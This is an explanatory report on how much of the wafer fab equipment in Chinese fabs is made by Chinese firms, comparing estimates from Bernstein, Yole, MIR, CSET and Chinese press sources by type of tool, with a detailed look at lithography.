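# How much of China's chipmaking equipment is made in China, by type of tool

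## What does the domestic share measure, and why do estimates for 2025 run from 21% to 35%?

Chip factories, or fabs, build circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The machines they use are called wafer fab equipment, a term that excludes the machines that package and test finished chips. China buys more wafer fab equipment than any other country. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), a note from the brokerage Bernstein, estimates that China accounted for about two fifths of world spending in 2025. Most of China's spending goes to American, Japanese and Dutch firms.

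The domestic share is the fraction of chipmaking tools in Chinese fabs made by Chinese companies. Many sources call it the localization rate, or self-sufficiency. The Chinese government has tried to raise it for well over a decade. It has mattered more to people outside China since October 2022, when the United States greatly expanded its restrictions on selling chipmaking tools to China. The share matters for AI forecasts because it affects how many advanced chips China could make if foreign tools stopped arriving.

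Estimates of the domestic share for 2025 run from about 21% to 35%, a difference of some $7 billion of machines in a market of roughly $50 billion a year. Much of the difference seems to arise because sources use the same term for different measures.

### The tools and their makers

A wafer passes through the same few kinds of machine many times, as layer after layer of circuitry goes on.

| Tool | What it does | Main Chinese makers | Main foreign makers |
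|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, the resist | SMEE | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Resist processing ("track") | Spreads the resist before exposure and develops it afterwards | Kingsemi | Tokyo Electron |
| Etch | Cuts the pattern into the wafer | AMEC, Naura | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Deposition | Coats the wafer with very thin layers of material | Naura, Piotech, AMEC | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
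| Cleaning | Removes leftover resist and other residue | ACM Research's Shanghai arm, Naura | Screen, Tokyo Electron |
| Polishing (CMP) | Flattens the surface of the wafer between steps | Hwatsing | Applied Materials, Ebara |
| Ion implantation ("doping") | Fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts | Naura | Applied Materials, Axcelis |
| Process control | Measures wafers and looks for defects | Skyverse, Wuhan Jingce | KLA |

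Naura makes the widest range of tools of the Chinese firms. By 2025 it ranked fifth in the world by sales, up from eighth in 2022, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). Only ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron ranked higher.

### Three measures

The global share is Chinese makers' part of worldwide tool sales, wherever the buyer is. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University calculates it from revenue that toolmakers report to the research firm TechInsights, which fills gaps with public information and modelling. The data do not include the location of each sale or tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use. CSET assigns nationality by ownership, so it counts Mattson Technology, a US-based toolmaker that a Beijing investor bought in 2016, as Chinese.

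The purchase share is the percentage of one year's spending on chipmaking tools in China that goes to Chinese toolmakers. Most figures cited as the "localization rate" are purchase shares or appear to be.

The installed share is Chinese toolmakers' share of the tools in Chinese fabs. This definition is looser because a source can measure the share by number of machines or by value, and can include all the tools in the fabs or only those added that year. Fabs keep tools for many years, so a share of all installed tools should change slowly.

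Figures for 2023 show how much the choice of denominator matters. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts Chinese firms' share at 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6% of the equipment bought in China. The Chinese firms' sales are the same in both cases. If they sold only in China, the two figures would imply that China bought about a third of the world's equipment, because 3.2% is a third of 9.6%.

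CSIS also cited a Bernstein estimate of 15% for the purchase share. Both this figure and the 9.6% figure are meant to describe purchases in China, so the choice of denominator cannot explain the gap. CSIS left open which was more accurate.

### How Bernstein reaches 21%

Bernstein's is the best-documented of the estimates. Lin and colleagues name ten listed Chinese toolmakers (elsewhere in the same note they speak of eleven): AMEC, Naura, Piotech, ACM Research's Shanghai company, Kingsemi, PNC, Hwatsing, Leadmicro, Skyverse and Wuhan Jingce. They take each firm's revenue, adjust it to leave only sales of chip equipment in China, and add up the results. For foreign tools they use Chinese customs data on imports. The purchase share is then

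domestic revenue ÷ (domestic revenue + imports).

In 2025 imports rose 3% to $39.2 billion, and the Chinese makers' revenue rose 49% to about $11 billion. That revenue is just under 22% of the $50.2 billion total. Bernstein's own figure is 21%. Rounding probably explains the difference, since a breakdown by type of chip in the same note adds up to $49.7 billion, which leaves $10.5 billion for the Chinese makers, or 21.1%. Another chart in the note has a total of $50.6 billion, which would make the share 22.5%, so the last digit of these estimates is unreliable.

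The same series goes back to 2017. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Year | Spending on wafer fab equipment in China ($bn) | Chinese makers' purchase share | Implied Chinese sales ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7 | 4% | 0.3 |
| 2018 | 12 | 3% | 0.4 |
| 2019 | 14 | 4% | 0.6 |
| 2020 | 17 | 6% | 1.0 |
| 2021 | 23 | 8% | 1.8 |
| 2022 | 25 | 13% | 3.3 |
| 2023 | 37 | 14% | 5.2 |
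| 2024 | 45 | 16% | 7.2 |
| 2025 | 50 | 21% | 10.5 |

The rows before 2022 are less reliable than the later ones. Customs recorded $12.7 billion of imports in 2018, more than Bernstein's figure for the whole market that year, and imports also exceeded Bernstein's total in 2021. Imports plus Chinese revenue match the totals only from 2022 onward. Bernstein also draws on data from the research firm Gartner and the industry association SEMI, which may explain the mismatch.

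### Other estimates in the low twenties

Two research firms' estimates are close to Bernstein's. The Japanese firm MIR put the domestic share of wafer fab equipment at 21% in 2025, up from 10% in 2021. Nikkei published the figures, and two accounts of its report, 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速* (2026) and 齐's *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%* (2026), describe them as shares by value. MIR's figure for packaging and test equipment was higher, at 36%.

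*China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, from the French firm Yole Group, puts the domestic share at 8% for 2021 and 23.2% for 2025. Yole's scope is wider than Bernstein's. The product page for its full study, *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026*, includes wafer bonders and test equipment in the contents, and SMEE, which is not publicly traded, among the companies. Yet Yole's estimate of the Chinese market is smaller, at $46.7 billion. Taking 23.2% of that gives Chinese firms sales of $10.8 billion, which is within Bernstein's range of $10.5–11 billion. So the two estimates of Chinese firms' sales are roughly the same, and the shares differ by two points mainly because the estimates of foreign firms' sales differ. The match may be partly luck, since Yole's wider scope should have given it a larger total for Chinese firms.

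周 and 李 (2026), analysts at the Chinese brokerage Soochow Securities, expected a domestic share of 22% for 2025, up from 20% in 2024. This is close to Bernstein's estimate for 2025, but the two brokerages differ on how fast the share has grown. Soochow's estimate for 2017 is 13% and Bernstein's is 4%, so over eight years the share rose fivefold by Bernstein's figures and less than doubled by Soochow's.

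For 2024 the spread was wider still. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, relayed an estimate of 13.6%, below Bernstein's 16% and Soochow's 20%.

### What these sums leave out

Delays in booking revenue probably matter most. Lin and colleagues explain that Chinese toolmakers book a sale almost a year after the order, while foreign firms book it within one or two quarters because they can count a tool once it has shipped to China. In a fast-growing market, this lowers the measured Chinese share. Bernstein expects Chinese toolmakers to have revenue of $15 billion in 2026, mostly from orders placed in 2025. Comparing that revenue with 2025 imports would give a share of about 28%. This overcorrects, since foreign sales also lag orders, but it suggests that the difference in timing could lower the share by several percentage points.

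Chinese fabs have stockpiled foreign tools, buying them ahead of need for fear of losing access later. CSIS notes that in July 2024 the heads of ASML and the Dutch deposition firm ASM told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb their purchases, which suggests that many machines were still waiting to be installed. Lin, Rasgon and colleagues (2026), in a second *China Semicap* note from the same month, see a further sign of stockpiling in the Chinese revenue of ASML and KLA, which grew by around 30% a year from 2018 to 2024 and then fell in 2025, although the two firms faced very little local competition. Stockpiling makes the purchase share a poor guide to which tools the fabs are running, though the share still correctly measures what they bought.

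Estimates can also miss toolmakers that publish no accounts. Bernstein's list leaves out SMEE, the main Chinese lithography firm, and although Bernstein mentions estimates for private companies, it names none of them. CSIS warns that none of its data sources would capture equipment that Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries build for Huawei's own network of chip factories. The TechInsights data behind CSET's global shares have the same gap. Other firms are missing too. An industry official quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* counted around ten developers in lithography alone, and often more than ten or even twenty in other kinds of tool. Many of these may sell very little so far.

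The Chinese total could instead be too high if Bernstein underestimates Naura's sales of equipment for making batteries and solar cells. Industry sources told CSIS that these sales make up about 18% of Naura's revenue, but the company's public accounts don't list them separately, so Bernstein has to estimate how much to exclude.

The domestic share also depends on which buyers are counted. Foreign-owned fabs in China spent about $2.1 billion on tools in 2025, according to Bernstein. Excluding them would raise the share from 21% to 22%, assuming they bought no Chinese tools.

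### Where the 35% comes from

The 35% figure seems to come from the China Semiconductor Industry Association. In January 2026, TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) relayed it from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which cited the Chinese outlet Jiemian. The share of domestic equipment "used in China" had risen from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. Van Gerven's *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (2026), in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, reports the same increase but gives no more detail than TrendForce on how the association calculated it.

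The wording has since shifted. *China lifts semiconductor equipment localization to 35%*, by Li and Gao in the Taiwanese paper DIGITIMES, refers to equipment "used in 2025". *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, published by Wang (2026) in the same paper in September, refers to "tools installed at fabs in China in 2025" and again reports a rise from about 25%. The second phrase could mean tools installed during the year or all tools in place by the end of it.

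*中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, comes closest to defining the domestic share. It cites two figures for 2025 from the Chinese analysis firm JiWei, 23% by sales and 35% by installation. The sales figure is the domestic part of what Chinese companies spent on new equipment that year. The installation figure covers equipment already inside the fabs, and the article explains it as roughly one machine in three. The installation figure was 25% a year earlier. The association gives the same 25% and 35%, so it and JiWei are very likely reporting one measurement. JiWei's sales figure agrees with Yole's and nearly with Bernstein's.

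That account conflicts with Bernstein's yearly figures, at least if it refers to value. It would explain most of the disagreement, with Chinese tools making up a little over a fifth of Chinese fabs' spending and a third of their machines. But the table above shows that Chinese makers supplied only about $30 billion of the $230 billion that fabs in China spent from 2017 to 2025, or 13%. Using customs imports in place of Bernstein's totals gives the same result, and including tools from before 2017, when Chinese makers sold even less, would lower it. Because no year's purchases were more than 21% Chinese, the stock cannot be 35% Chinese by value unless very large numbers of the foreign machines were never installed or have already been removed.

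Counting machines instead of money helps explain the higher estimate, because Chinese tools are cheaper on average and the most expensive machines, those for lithography, are nearly all foreign. But it doesn't explain how fast the share rose. For the Chinese share of all installed machines to rise from 25% to 35% in a single year, the share among newly installed machines must be far higher. If the number of machines grew in line with spending, with 180 installed from 2017 to 2024 for every 50 installed in 2025, then about 71% of those installed in 2025 would have to be Chinese. With a fifth of the money going to Chinese makers, the average foreign machine would have to cost about nine times as much as the average Chinese one.

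The numbers fit much better if the 35% counts only machines installed in 2025. A share of 35% by number and 21% by value implies that the average foreign machine cost about twice as much as the average Chinese one. The 2024 shares, 25% by number and 16% by value, imply that it cost about 1.75 times as much. Both ratios are plausible, and they are close to each other. This reading also fits DIGITIMES' wording, but it conflicts with the plain meaning of the Korean article, and no source confirms it.

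The association may be counting a different set of tools from MIR, but that would not fully explain why its figure is 35% and MIR's is 21%, because its figures for etch and deposition are also higher than Bernstein's. Including packaging and test equipment would not close the gap. MIR puts the domestic share of that equipment at 36%, so combining it with the 21% for other tools would give 35% only if packaging and test took more than nine tenths of all spending. If they took 15%, to pick an illustrative figure, the total would be about 23%. A narrower scope is harder to rule out. 芯智讯 describes the association's 35% as a composite rate for "mainstream equipment", which might exclude some of the tools where Chinese makers are weakest. But raising the share from 21% to 35% this way would require excluding about $20 billion of foreign tools, which is half of all imports and probably more than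 lithography alone.

The omissions in Bernstein's sum don't easily explain the gap either. To explain it alone, unlisted makers would need 2025 sales of more than $10 billion, as much as all the listed makers together. Stockpiling alone would explain it only if half of that year's imports were still in storage. A combination is less far-fetched. If the numerator is the $15 billion of later revenue, a little over a quarter of the imports would need to be in storage. So 35% could conceivably be the domestic share, by value, of the equipment fabs put into use in 2025, but only with generous assumptions on both counts.

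The 35% figure is much less likely to be a share of purchases, though some reports present it that way. The consultancy Deloitte China also gives 35% for 2025, alongside a market of $55.9 billion, according to Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026). Together, these numbers imply sales by Chinese makers of $19.6 billion, nearly twice Bernstein's or Yole's figure. That would be 14% of the $136.2 billion world market in TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. But *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), CSET's update for 2025, found that Chinese makers had at most 12.6% of world sales in any major tool category, and their overall share, an average across categories, cannot exceed the highest of them. Bernstein's $10.5 billion is about 8% of the same world market, which is consistent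 with that limit. Perhaps Deloitte combined the association's percentage with a market total from another source.

A short note on method from the association or JiWei would settle the matter if it stated whether they count machines or money, which tools they include, and whether "installed" refers to equipment added in one year or to everything in the fabs. Among the press reports of the 35%, only 이 discusses the basis of the count, describing it as equipment already in the fabs and about one machine in three, which is hard to reconcile with a rise of ten points in a single year. None of the reports lists the tools included.

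## Which types of tool do Chinese makers supply most, and which least?

Chinese toolmakers have their largest shares in polishing, etch, deposition and cleaning, where they took roughly 30% of what fabs in China spent on each type of tool in 2025. They took a little over a tenth in ion implantation and process control, and the least in lithography.

The table compares estimates for China with CSET's figures for shares of world sales. The 2024 world shares come from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (2025), the 2025 shares from Dohmen and Feldgoise, and several of the 2019 shares from *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021).

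| Tool | Yole: purchases in China, 2025 | Bernstein: purchases in China, 2025 | Chinese press via TrendForce: basis not stated, 2025 | CSET: world sales, 2019 | CSET: world sales, 2024 | CSET: world sales, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | over 30% | – | – | 1.1% | almost 11% (2023) | 12.6% |
| Etch and cleaning | over 30% | – | – | under 3% | almost 9% | 10.2% |
| Dry etch alone | – | 31% | over 40% (all etch) | about 2% | 11% | – |
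| Deposition | over 30% | 27% | over 40% | 2% | 7% | 9.8% |
| Atomic layer deposition alone | – | – | – | 1.0% | under 1% | – |
| Ion implantation | about 12% | 13% | – | under 2% | – | up 2.8 points on 2024 |
| Process control | about 12% | 10% | 25% | about 1.5% | – | – |
| Resist processing | about 12% | low single digits | – | 0.7% | – | – |
| Lithography | under 5% | low single digits | 18% | – | – | 0.2% |

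Yole's figure for polishing includes tools that thin the wafer. The 2019 figure for process control is an average of Khan and colleagues' figures for its sub-types, weighted by market size.

The sources agree much more closely on how the types of tool rank than on the share Chinese makers supply. In all three sets of estimates for China, the shares for etch and deposition are well above that for process control, which is above that for lithography. TrendForce's *China's Semiconductor Equipment Industry Booming, Self-Sufficiency to Reach 50% by 2025?* (2025) gives nearly the same order for 2024. It lists resist stripping, cleaning and etch as the tools with the highest shares, and process control, resist processing, lithography and ion implantation as those with low shares.

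MIR and Bernstein both put the overall purchase share at 21%, but their figures for etch differ by several points. MIR's etch figure, as relayed by 芯智讯, is 37%. Yole and Bernstein disagree most, in relative terms, on resist processing. Yole's lithography figure seems to include machines for advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely together. Its resist-processing figure may include them too, which could explain part of the gap.

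The Chinese press figures are higher than Bernstein's for every type of tool they cover. The press figures may be based on the number of machines rather than the money spent on them, though nothing in the reports confirms this. That would explain the difference if the average foreign machine cost at least 1.5 times as much as the average Chinese one in etch, at least 1.8 times as much in deposition and three times as much in process control. Those ratios are believable.

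### Why world shares are lower

CSET's percentages are shares of worldwide tool purchases, not of the tools in Chinese fabs. The total includes everything bought by fabs in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere, which buy very little Chinese equipment.

Dividing Chinese makers' 2025 world shares by 0.4 gives a rough estimate of their shares of the Chinese market: about 32% for polishing, 26% for etch and cleaning, and 25% for deposition. This assumes that they sell only in China and that China buys 40% of every type of tool, as Bernstein estimates it does of all wafer fab equipment. Neither assumption holds exactly. AMEC, for example, has sold etch tools to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The estimates are still close to Yole's and Bernstein's figures, which is some reassurance because CSET's data come from a different source.

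By the same arithmetic, the press figure for deposition is unlikely to be a share of spending. If Chinese makers had 9.8% of world sales and over 40% of the Chinese market, China would be buying less than a quarter of the world's deposition tools.

Some test equipment, which falls outside wafer fab equipment, has a much higher Chinese share. CSET found that in 2024 Chinese firms had 69% of world sales of testers for linear and discrete devices, which are relatively simple chips. But Dohmen and Feldgoise report that in 2025 Chinese firms lost world share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tools, and gained share only in wafer fab equipment.

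### Polishing

China's share of world sales of polishing tools rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, and almost all of that gain came from one company, Hwatsing. Tsinghua University's holding company and the Tianjin city government set up Hwatsing in 2013, building on research that began at the university in 2000. Its 2024 annual report lists four of China's leading chipmakers as users: SMIC and Hua Hong, which make chips to order, and YMTC and CXMT, which make memory.

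CSET attributes part of this success to polishing machines being less complex than most other chipmaking tools, though fabs need them to flatten each wafer dozens of times. Khan and colleagues reported that Hwatsing's tools already handled 300 mm wafers, the size modern fabs use, and were supposedly suitable for nodes down to 14 nm. American firms still had 60% of the world market in 2024.

Polishing tools add little to the overall domestic share because the market for them is small. It was worth about $1.4 billion worldwide in 2019, compared with $13 billion for deposition tools.

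### Etch and cleaning

Etch contributes far more. MIR estimates that the domestic share of China's etch purchases rose from 10% in 2021 to 37% in 2025. Naura has 48% of Chinese makers' dry-etch sales and AMEC has 47%, according to Lin and colleagues. Dry etching cuts with gases, while wet etching uses liquids, and advanced chips rely mostly on dry etching. Naura and AMEC each had about 5% of an $18.5 billion world market in 2024, or a little over $900 million. American makers had 59% and Japanese makers 29%.

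Chinese toolmakers had a head start in etching. Khan and colleagues described AMEC's dry-etch machines as perhaps the most advanced tools any Chinese toolmaker sold. TSMC was using them on its 7 nm and 5 nm lines, though not for the finest features. The United States had dropped dry-etch tools from its export control list in 2016 because China could already make competitive ones. The main gap was atomic layer etching, which removes material in extremely thin layers and matters for the smallest features below 10 nm. No Chinese firm had developed a tool for it.

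In January 2026 TrendForce relayed a report that AMEC's 5 nm etching tool had entered validation on TSMC's advanced lines. If TSMC was already using AMEC's tools at 5 nm five years earlier, the report probably concerns a newer model or a more demanding step.

In dry stripping, which removes leftover resist, much of the Chinese share comes from Mattson, the Beijing-owned American firm. Khan and colleagues listed Mattson as American and gave Chinese firms 0% of the market in 2019. CSET's later analysis counts Mattson as Chinese, following the ownership rule of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, CSET's public data tool. It gives China 35% in 2024, level with Japan and up 17 points since 2019. Comparing the 35% with the earlier 0% would make the gain look about twice as large as it was.

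Part of that gain came from Naura, which sold its first dry strippers in 2024 and took 7% of the market that year. Stripping is a $300 million market, so Mattson's sales in it add less than half a percentage point to China's world share in etch and cleaning. Bernstein does not name Mattson among its Chinese toolmakers, and presumably counts any machines Mattson ships to China as imports.

Chinese makers' share of cleaning tools has grown more slowly, from 23% in 2021 to 30% in 2025 by MIR's estimate. Their share in etch started well below that in cleaning and overtook it. Bernstein found that Chinese makers' cleaning sales grew only 8% in 2025, which it called surprisingly slow, while their sales of all tools grew by about half. Late booking of revenue may have held down the growth in cleaning, as Lin and colleagues say it is why ACM Research and Piotech lost some ground in deposition. ACM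 has nonetheless won orders for Hua Hong's 28 nm lines, according to TrendForce.

### Deposition

The average for deposition covers tools with very different Chinese shares, as CSET's breakdown for 2024 makes clear.

| Type of deposition | China's share of world sales, 2024 | Change since 2019 (points) | Chinese makers behind the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical vapour deposition | 10% | +9 | Naura |
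| Chemical vapour deposition | 7% | +6 | Piotech, Naura |
| Tube furnaces (diffusion and deposition) | – | +8 | – |
| Deposition for products other than integrated circuits | largest of any country | +13 | – |
| Atomic layer deposition | under 1% | no gain | – |

Physical vapour deposition turns a solid or liquid into vapour that condenses on the wafer, and fabs use it mainly for metals. Naura's share of the market for these tools rose from 1% to 10% in five years, though American firms still had 86%. Chemical vapour deposition forms the film from gases. Piotech's share of that market rose by four percentage points, nearly all of it in 2023 and 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*, citing Nikkei, reports that Piotech's 2025 revenue was roughly 13 times its 2020 level and AMEC's was more than five times its own. Naura is still by far the largest Chinese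 supplier of deposition tools, with 65% of Chinese makers' sales of them in 2025 by Bernstein's estimate. AMEC's share of those sales rose from 1% to 3%.

Atomic layer deposition builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time, and the most advanced chips depend on it. Chinese makers had about 1% of world sales in 2019 and no more than that in 2024. However, Khan and colleagues found that Piotech and Naura were both selling atomic layer tools for several uses at 14 nm, and possibly at more advanced nodes. CSET warns that market share lags behind innovation and is a poor guide to what a company can build. The low share may mean that the Chinese tools fall short, or that fabs have not finished testing them.

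The deposition figure includes less demanding tools for making products other than integrated circuits, such as tiny mechanical sensors and disk drives. These tools made up about 7% of deposition spending in 2019. If they still do, they account for at least one percentage point of China's 7% world share for 2024, and that point is unrelated to making processors or memory.

### Two cases inside fabs

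Figures from individual fabs can be much higher than any national average. TrendForce, relaying the Chinese outlet Jiemian, reports that Naura's oxidation and diffusion furnaces account for more than 60% of "the equipment" on SMIC's 28 nm lines. These furnaces heat wafers in a tube to grow an oxide layer or to spread added atoms through the silicon. The figure must mean more than 60% of the furnaces of this kind, since furnaces are used for only a small part of the work in a fab. It also covers a mature node and a type of tool that Naura already sold for 28 nm and older nodes in 2019, when China had 3.1% of the world market for tube furnaces.

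The other case is YMTC, which makes 3D NAND, a type of memory with many stacked layers of cells that takes a lot of deposition to make. Piotech's share of the plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition machines on YMTC's lines doubled from 15% to 30%, according to the same report, which gives no dates. For its share of all installed machines to rise that much, YMTC would have to add about 21 machines for every 100 it already had, even if it bought them all from Piotech. Either Piotech has won most of the recent orders or the figure covers only newer lines. Both would be a real advance in a demanding fab, but in only one of several types of deposition.

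### Ion implantation, process control and resist processing

Ion implantation changed most in 2025. Dohmen and Feldgoise found that China's share of world sales rose by 2.8 percentage points, its largest gain in any category, after falling over the previous five years. Lin and colleagues report that Chinese makers' sales rose 86%. Much of that growth came from Naura, which booked its first implanter revenue in 2025 and accounted for 27% of Chinese makers' sales that year. Without Naura, those sales would have grown by about 36%. A one-year jump like this is weak evidence about the next year.

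In 2019, Chinese implanters were mostly for undemanding work. Khan and colleagues identified two minor producers: a state-owned defence group whose machines reached 28 nm, and a firm that supplied solar cell makers. Yole Group still lists high-energy implanters, which place atoms deep in the silicon, among the technologies the industry is working towards.

In process control, Chinese sales rose 63% in 2025, and Bernstein's estimate of the domestic share reached 10%. Chinese makers had started from a very low base. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2021) found serious weaknesses in almost every kind of tool, and singled out lithography, metrology and inspection. According to Khan and colleagues, Chinese firms had 3.4% of world sales of tools that measure the width of circuit features in 2019, and 1.3% in defect inspection. They had no sales in the segment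 of almost $1 billion for tools that inspect photomasks, the patterned plates that lithography machines project onto the wafer, because they made none. In its 2026 study, Yole still describes high-end metrology and inspection as dependent on foreign suppliers.

China's domestic supply of resist-processing tools, called tracks, depends heavily on Kingsemi, the only Chinese maker that Khan and colleagues found. Its tracks worked with older kinds of lithography but not with immersion DUV or EUV, for which Japanese firms supplied the tracks.

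### Mature and advanced nodes

The averages for each type of tool also combine old manufacturing processes with new ones. 이 interprets the rise in installed Chinese equipment as fabs first installing the tools that are easiest to develop. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) reports that foreign makers are steadily losing share in cleaning, etch and deposition at mature nodes, but that Chinese tools capable of 7 nm are still at an early stage.

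TrendForce considers the lack of close feedback between toolmakers and fabs the critical barrier at advanced nodes. Fabs judge a tool by its yield, the share of chips that work, and a toolmaker can improve yield only by adjusting the machine on a customer's production line over a long period. In 2021, CSET reported that Chinese toolmakers struggled to find fabs willing to work with them through years of testing.

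Foreign toolmakers' sales in China in 2025 are further evidence of a gap between nodes. Revenue in China rose 36% at Lam Research, which specialises in etch and deposition, but fell 20% at Tokyo Electron and 12% at Applied Materials. Lin and colleagues think the main reason is that most of the new demand came from fabs making advanced logic chips, such as processors. Lam has a larger share of that market, and export rules still allow most dry-etch tools. If they are right, Chinese fabs expanding at advanced nodes bought more foreign machines in the categories where Chinese makers are strongest.

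A domestic share of 31% in dry etch could therefore combine very different shares on advanced and mature lines. As a hypothetical example, if advanced lines accounted for 40% of etch spending and bought 15% of their etch machines, by value, from Chinese makers, the domestic share on mature lines would be about 42%.

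## Why is the share lowest in lithography, and are Chinese immersion machines changing that?

Chinese makers probably took no more than a few percent of what fabs in China spent on lithography in 2025, and perhaps less than 1%. They sell mostly older kinds of machine, which account for little of the spending. In 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai began producing immersion machines, the most advanced kind that China can still buy from abroad. It plans about 20 for 2027, which could raise the lithography share to between 9% and 23% if fabs accept them all.

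### Five generations of machine

The narrowest line a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. The factor k depends on the process and is about 0.28 at best in practice. Makers have therefore moved to shorter wavelengths, from mercury lamps (i-line) to krypton fluoride (KrF) and argon fluoride (ArF) lasers, and then to extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) from hot tin. The industry calls the KrF and ArF machines deep ultraviolet, or DUV.

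Immersion machines use the same 193 nm ArF light as the earlier dry machines, but a layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to as much as 1.35. This lets them print lines about 40 nm wide. A 7 nm chip needs finer lines than that, although "7 nm" is a label rather than a measurement. Fabs make the finer lines by multipatterning, or exposing the same layer several times with different patterns. Each extra exposure adds alignment errors and lowers the yield.

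The node ranges below come from TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025), and the sales shares come from the investment site Zacks. Most of the last column draws on *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Machine | Wavelength | Nodes | Part of ASML's system sales, 2025 | Chinese supply |
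|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 nm | 250–800 nm | 1% | SMEE sells these |
| KrF | 248 nm | 130–180 nm | 4% | SMEE sold some in the early 2010s |
| Dry ArF | 193 nm | 65–130 nm | 2% | SMEE prototype in 2011, no commercial sales |
| Immersion ArF | 193 nm | 7–45 nm | 42% | Production began in 2026 |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 3–16 nm | 48% | One prototype, no working chips |

ASML makes 90% of its system sales from immersion and EUV machines, and there is no evidence that SMEE has sold either. SMEE was founded in 2002 to build DUV machines, but only its i-line machines have sold steadily. Its KrF machine brought in about $50 million before the company dropped it for lack of interest. In December 2023 a shareholder wrote online that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine, then quickly deleted the post. Two years later China's science ministry announced a contract for an SMEE machine, the SSC800/10.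 The model number revived the rumour, but the machine was probably a KrF one.

Most of SMEE's customers have used its machines for packaging, where the patterns are much coarser than on the wafer. SMEE moved that business into a new firm, AMIES, in 2025. TrendForce reports that SMEE is now displacing foreign i-line machines as well. CSET put Chinese firms at 4% of the world i-line market, but even a much larger share would hardly affect total spending on lithography.

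### Why a lithography machine is harder to copy than an etcher

A lithography machine has to create the pattern in the resist that an etcher later follows, and align it with the earlier layers to within a few nanometres. This takes a laser with a very stable wavelength, a lens with almost no distortion, and a stage that moves the wafer quickly and positions it precisely. An error in any of the three shows up in the pattern.

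ASML makes only about 15% of the parts of an EUV machine itself, according to TrendForce, and relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. The German firm Zeiss is its only source of lenses and mirrors. ASML has warned investors that it would effectively have to cease business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long, in a statement quoted by the US House Select Committee on the CCP. A Chinese rival therefore has to match Zeiss and ASML's laser maker, Cymer, as well as ASML. TrendForce reports that Chinese attempts to reverse-engineer foreign DUV machines damaged them, and that the owners had to ask ASML for help.

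Fabs also have less reason to try a new lithography supplier than a new etch supplier. They can use a Chinese etcher for one undemanding step and keep foreign machines for the rest. With lithography, small differences in calibration between brands misalign successive layers, and the lost chips can cost far more than the fab saved on the machine. TrendForce calls buying from more than one brand nearly impossible, but that must be an overstatement for the coarser layers if SMEE is winning i-line orders.

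Chinese toolmakers already get too little feedback from production, and fabs' reluctance to use their machines makes this worse. The AI Futures Project cites a Chinese chip executive who told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics, not industrial engineers, had checked the domestic machines, and that no chipmaker had dared to use them. Meanwhile, many Chinese fabs could still buy ASML's NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine that can make 7 nm chips.

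### How low is the share?

Bernstein puts the purchase share for lithography in the low single digits, and Yole puts it under 5%, mostly from machines for packaging. In June 2024, Nikkei reported a share of less than 1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China only produces 1% of critical litho chipmaking tools*. That figure combines exposure machines with the tools that develop the resist. CSET's figure of 0.2% of world sales in 2025 would be about $60 million, also under 1% of what China spent.

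TrendForce, citing the Chinese-language outlet Anue, gives a much higher domestic share of 18%, up about six percentage points since 2022. This figure can be checked against orders reported in the same article. State-backed buyers placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography tools and parts in 2025, worth about RMB 850 million ($120 million).

ASML's sales to China were far larger. Its worldwide system sales came to €24.5 billion in 2025, according to ASML's *Financial performance*, a chapter of its annual report. China's part was 33%, down from 41% in 2024, as ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* reports. That makes €8.1 billion, or roughly $9.1 billion. If the state-backed orders were the only Chinese sales, the domestic share would be

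120 ÷ (120 + 9,100) = 1.3%.

Adding the machines that Canon and Nikon sold in China would lower the share further. The average order was about $280,000, while an ASML immersion machine costs nearly $90 million, so most orders must have been for parts or small machines.

The recorded orders leave out private buyers, purchases without a public tender, and anything that Huawei's toolmakers built for Huawei's own fabs. But an 18% share by value would require Chinese sales of about $2 billion, which is nearly 17 times the recorded orders and almost a fifth of Bernstein's total for Chinese tools of all types. Unrecorded sales on that scale are very unlikely in a year when no Chinese firm had begun volume production of immersion machines.

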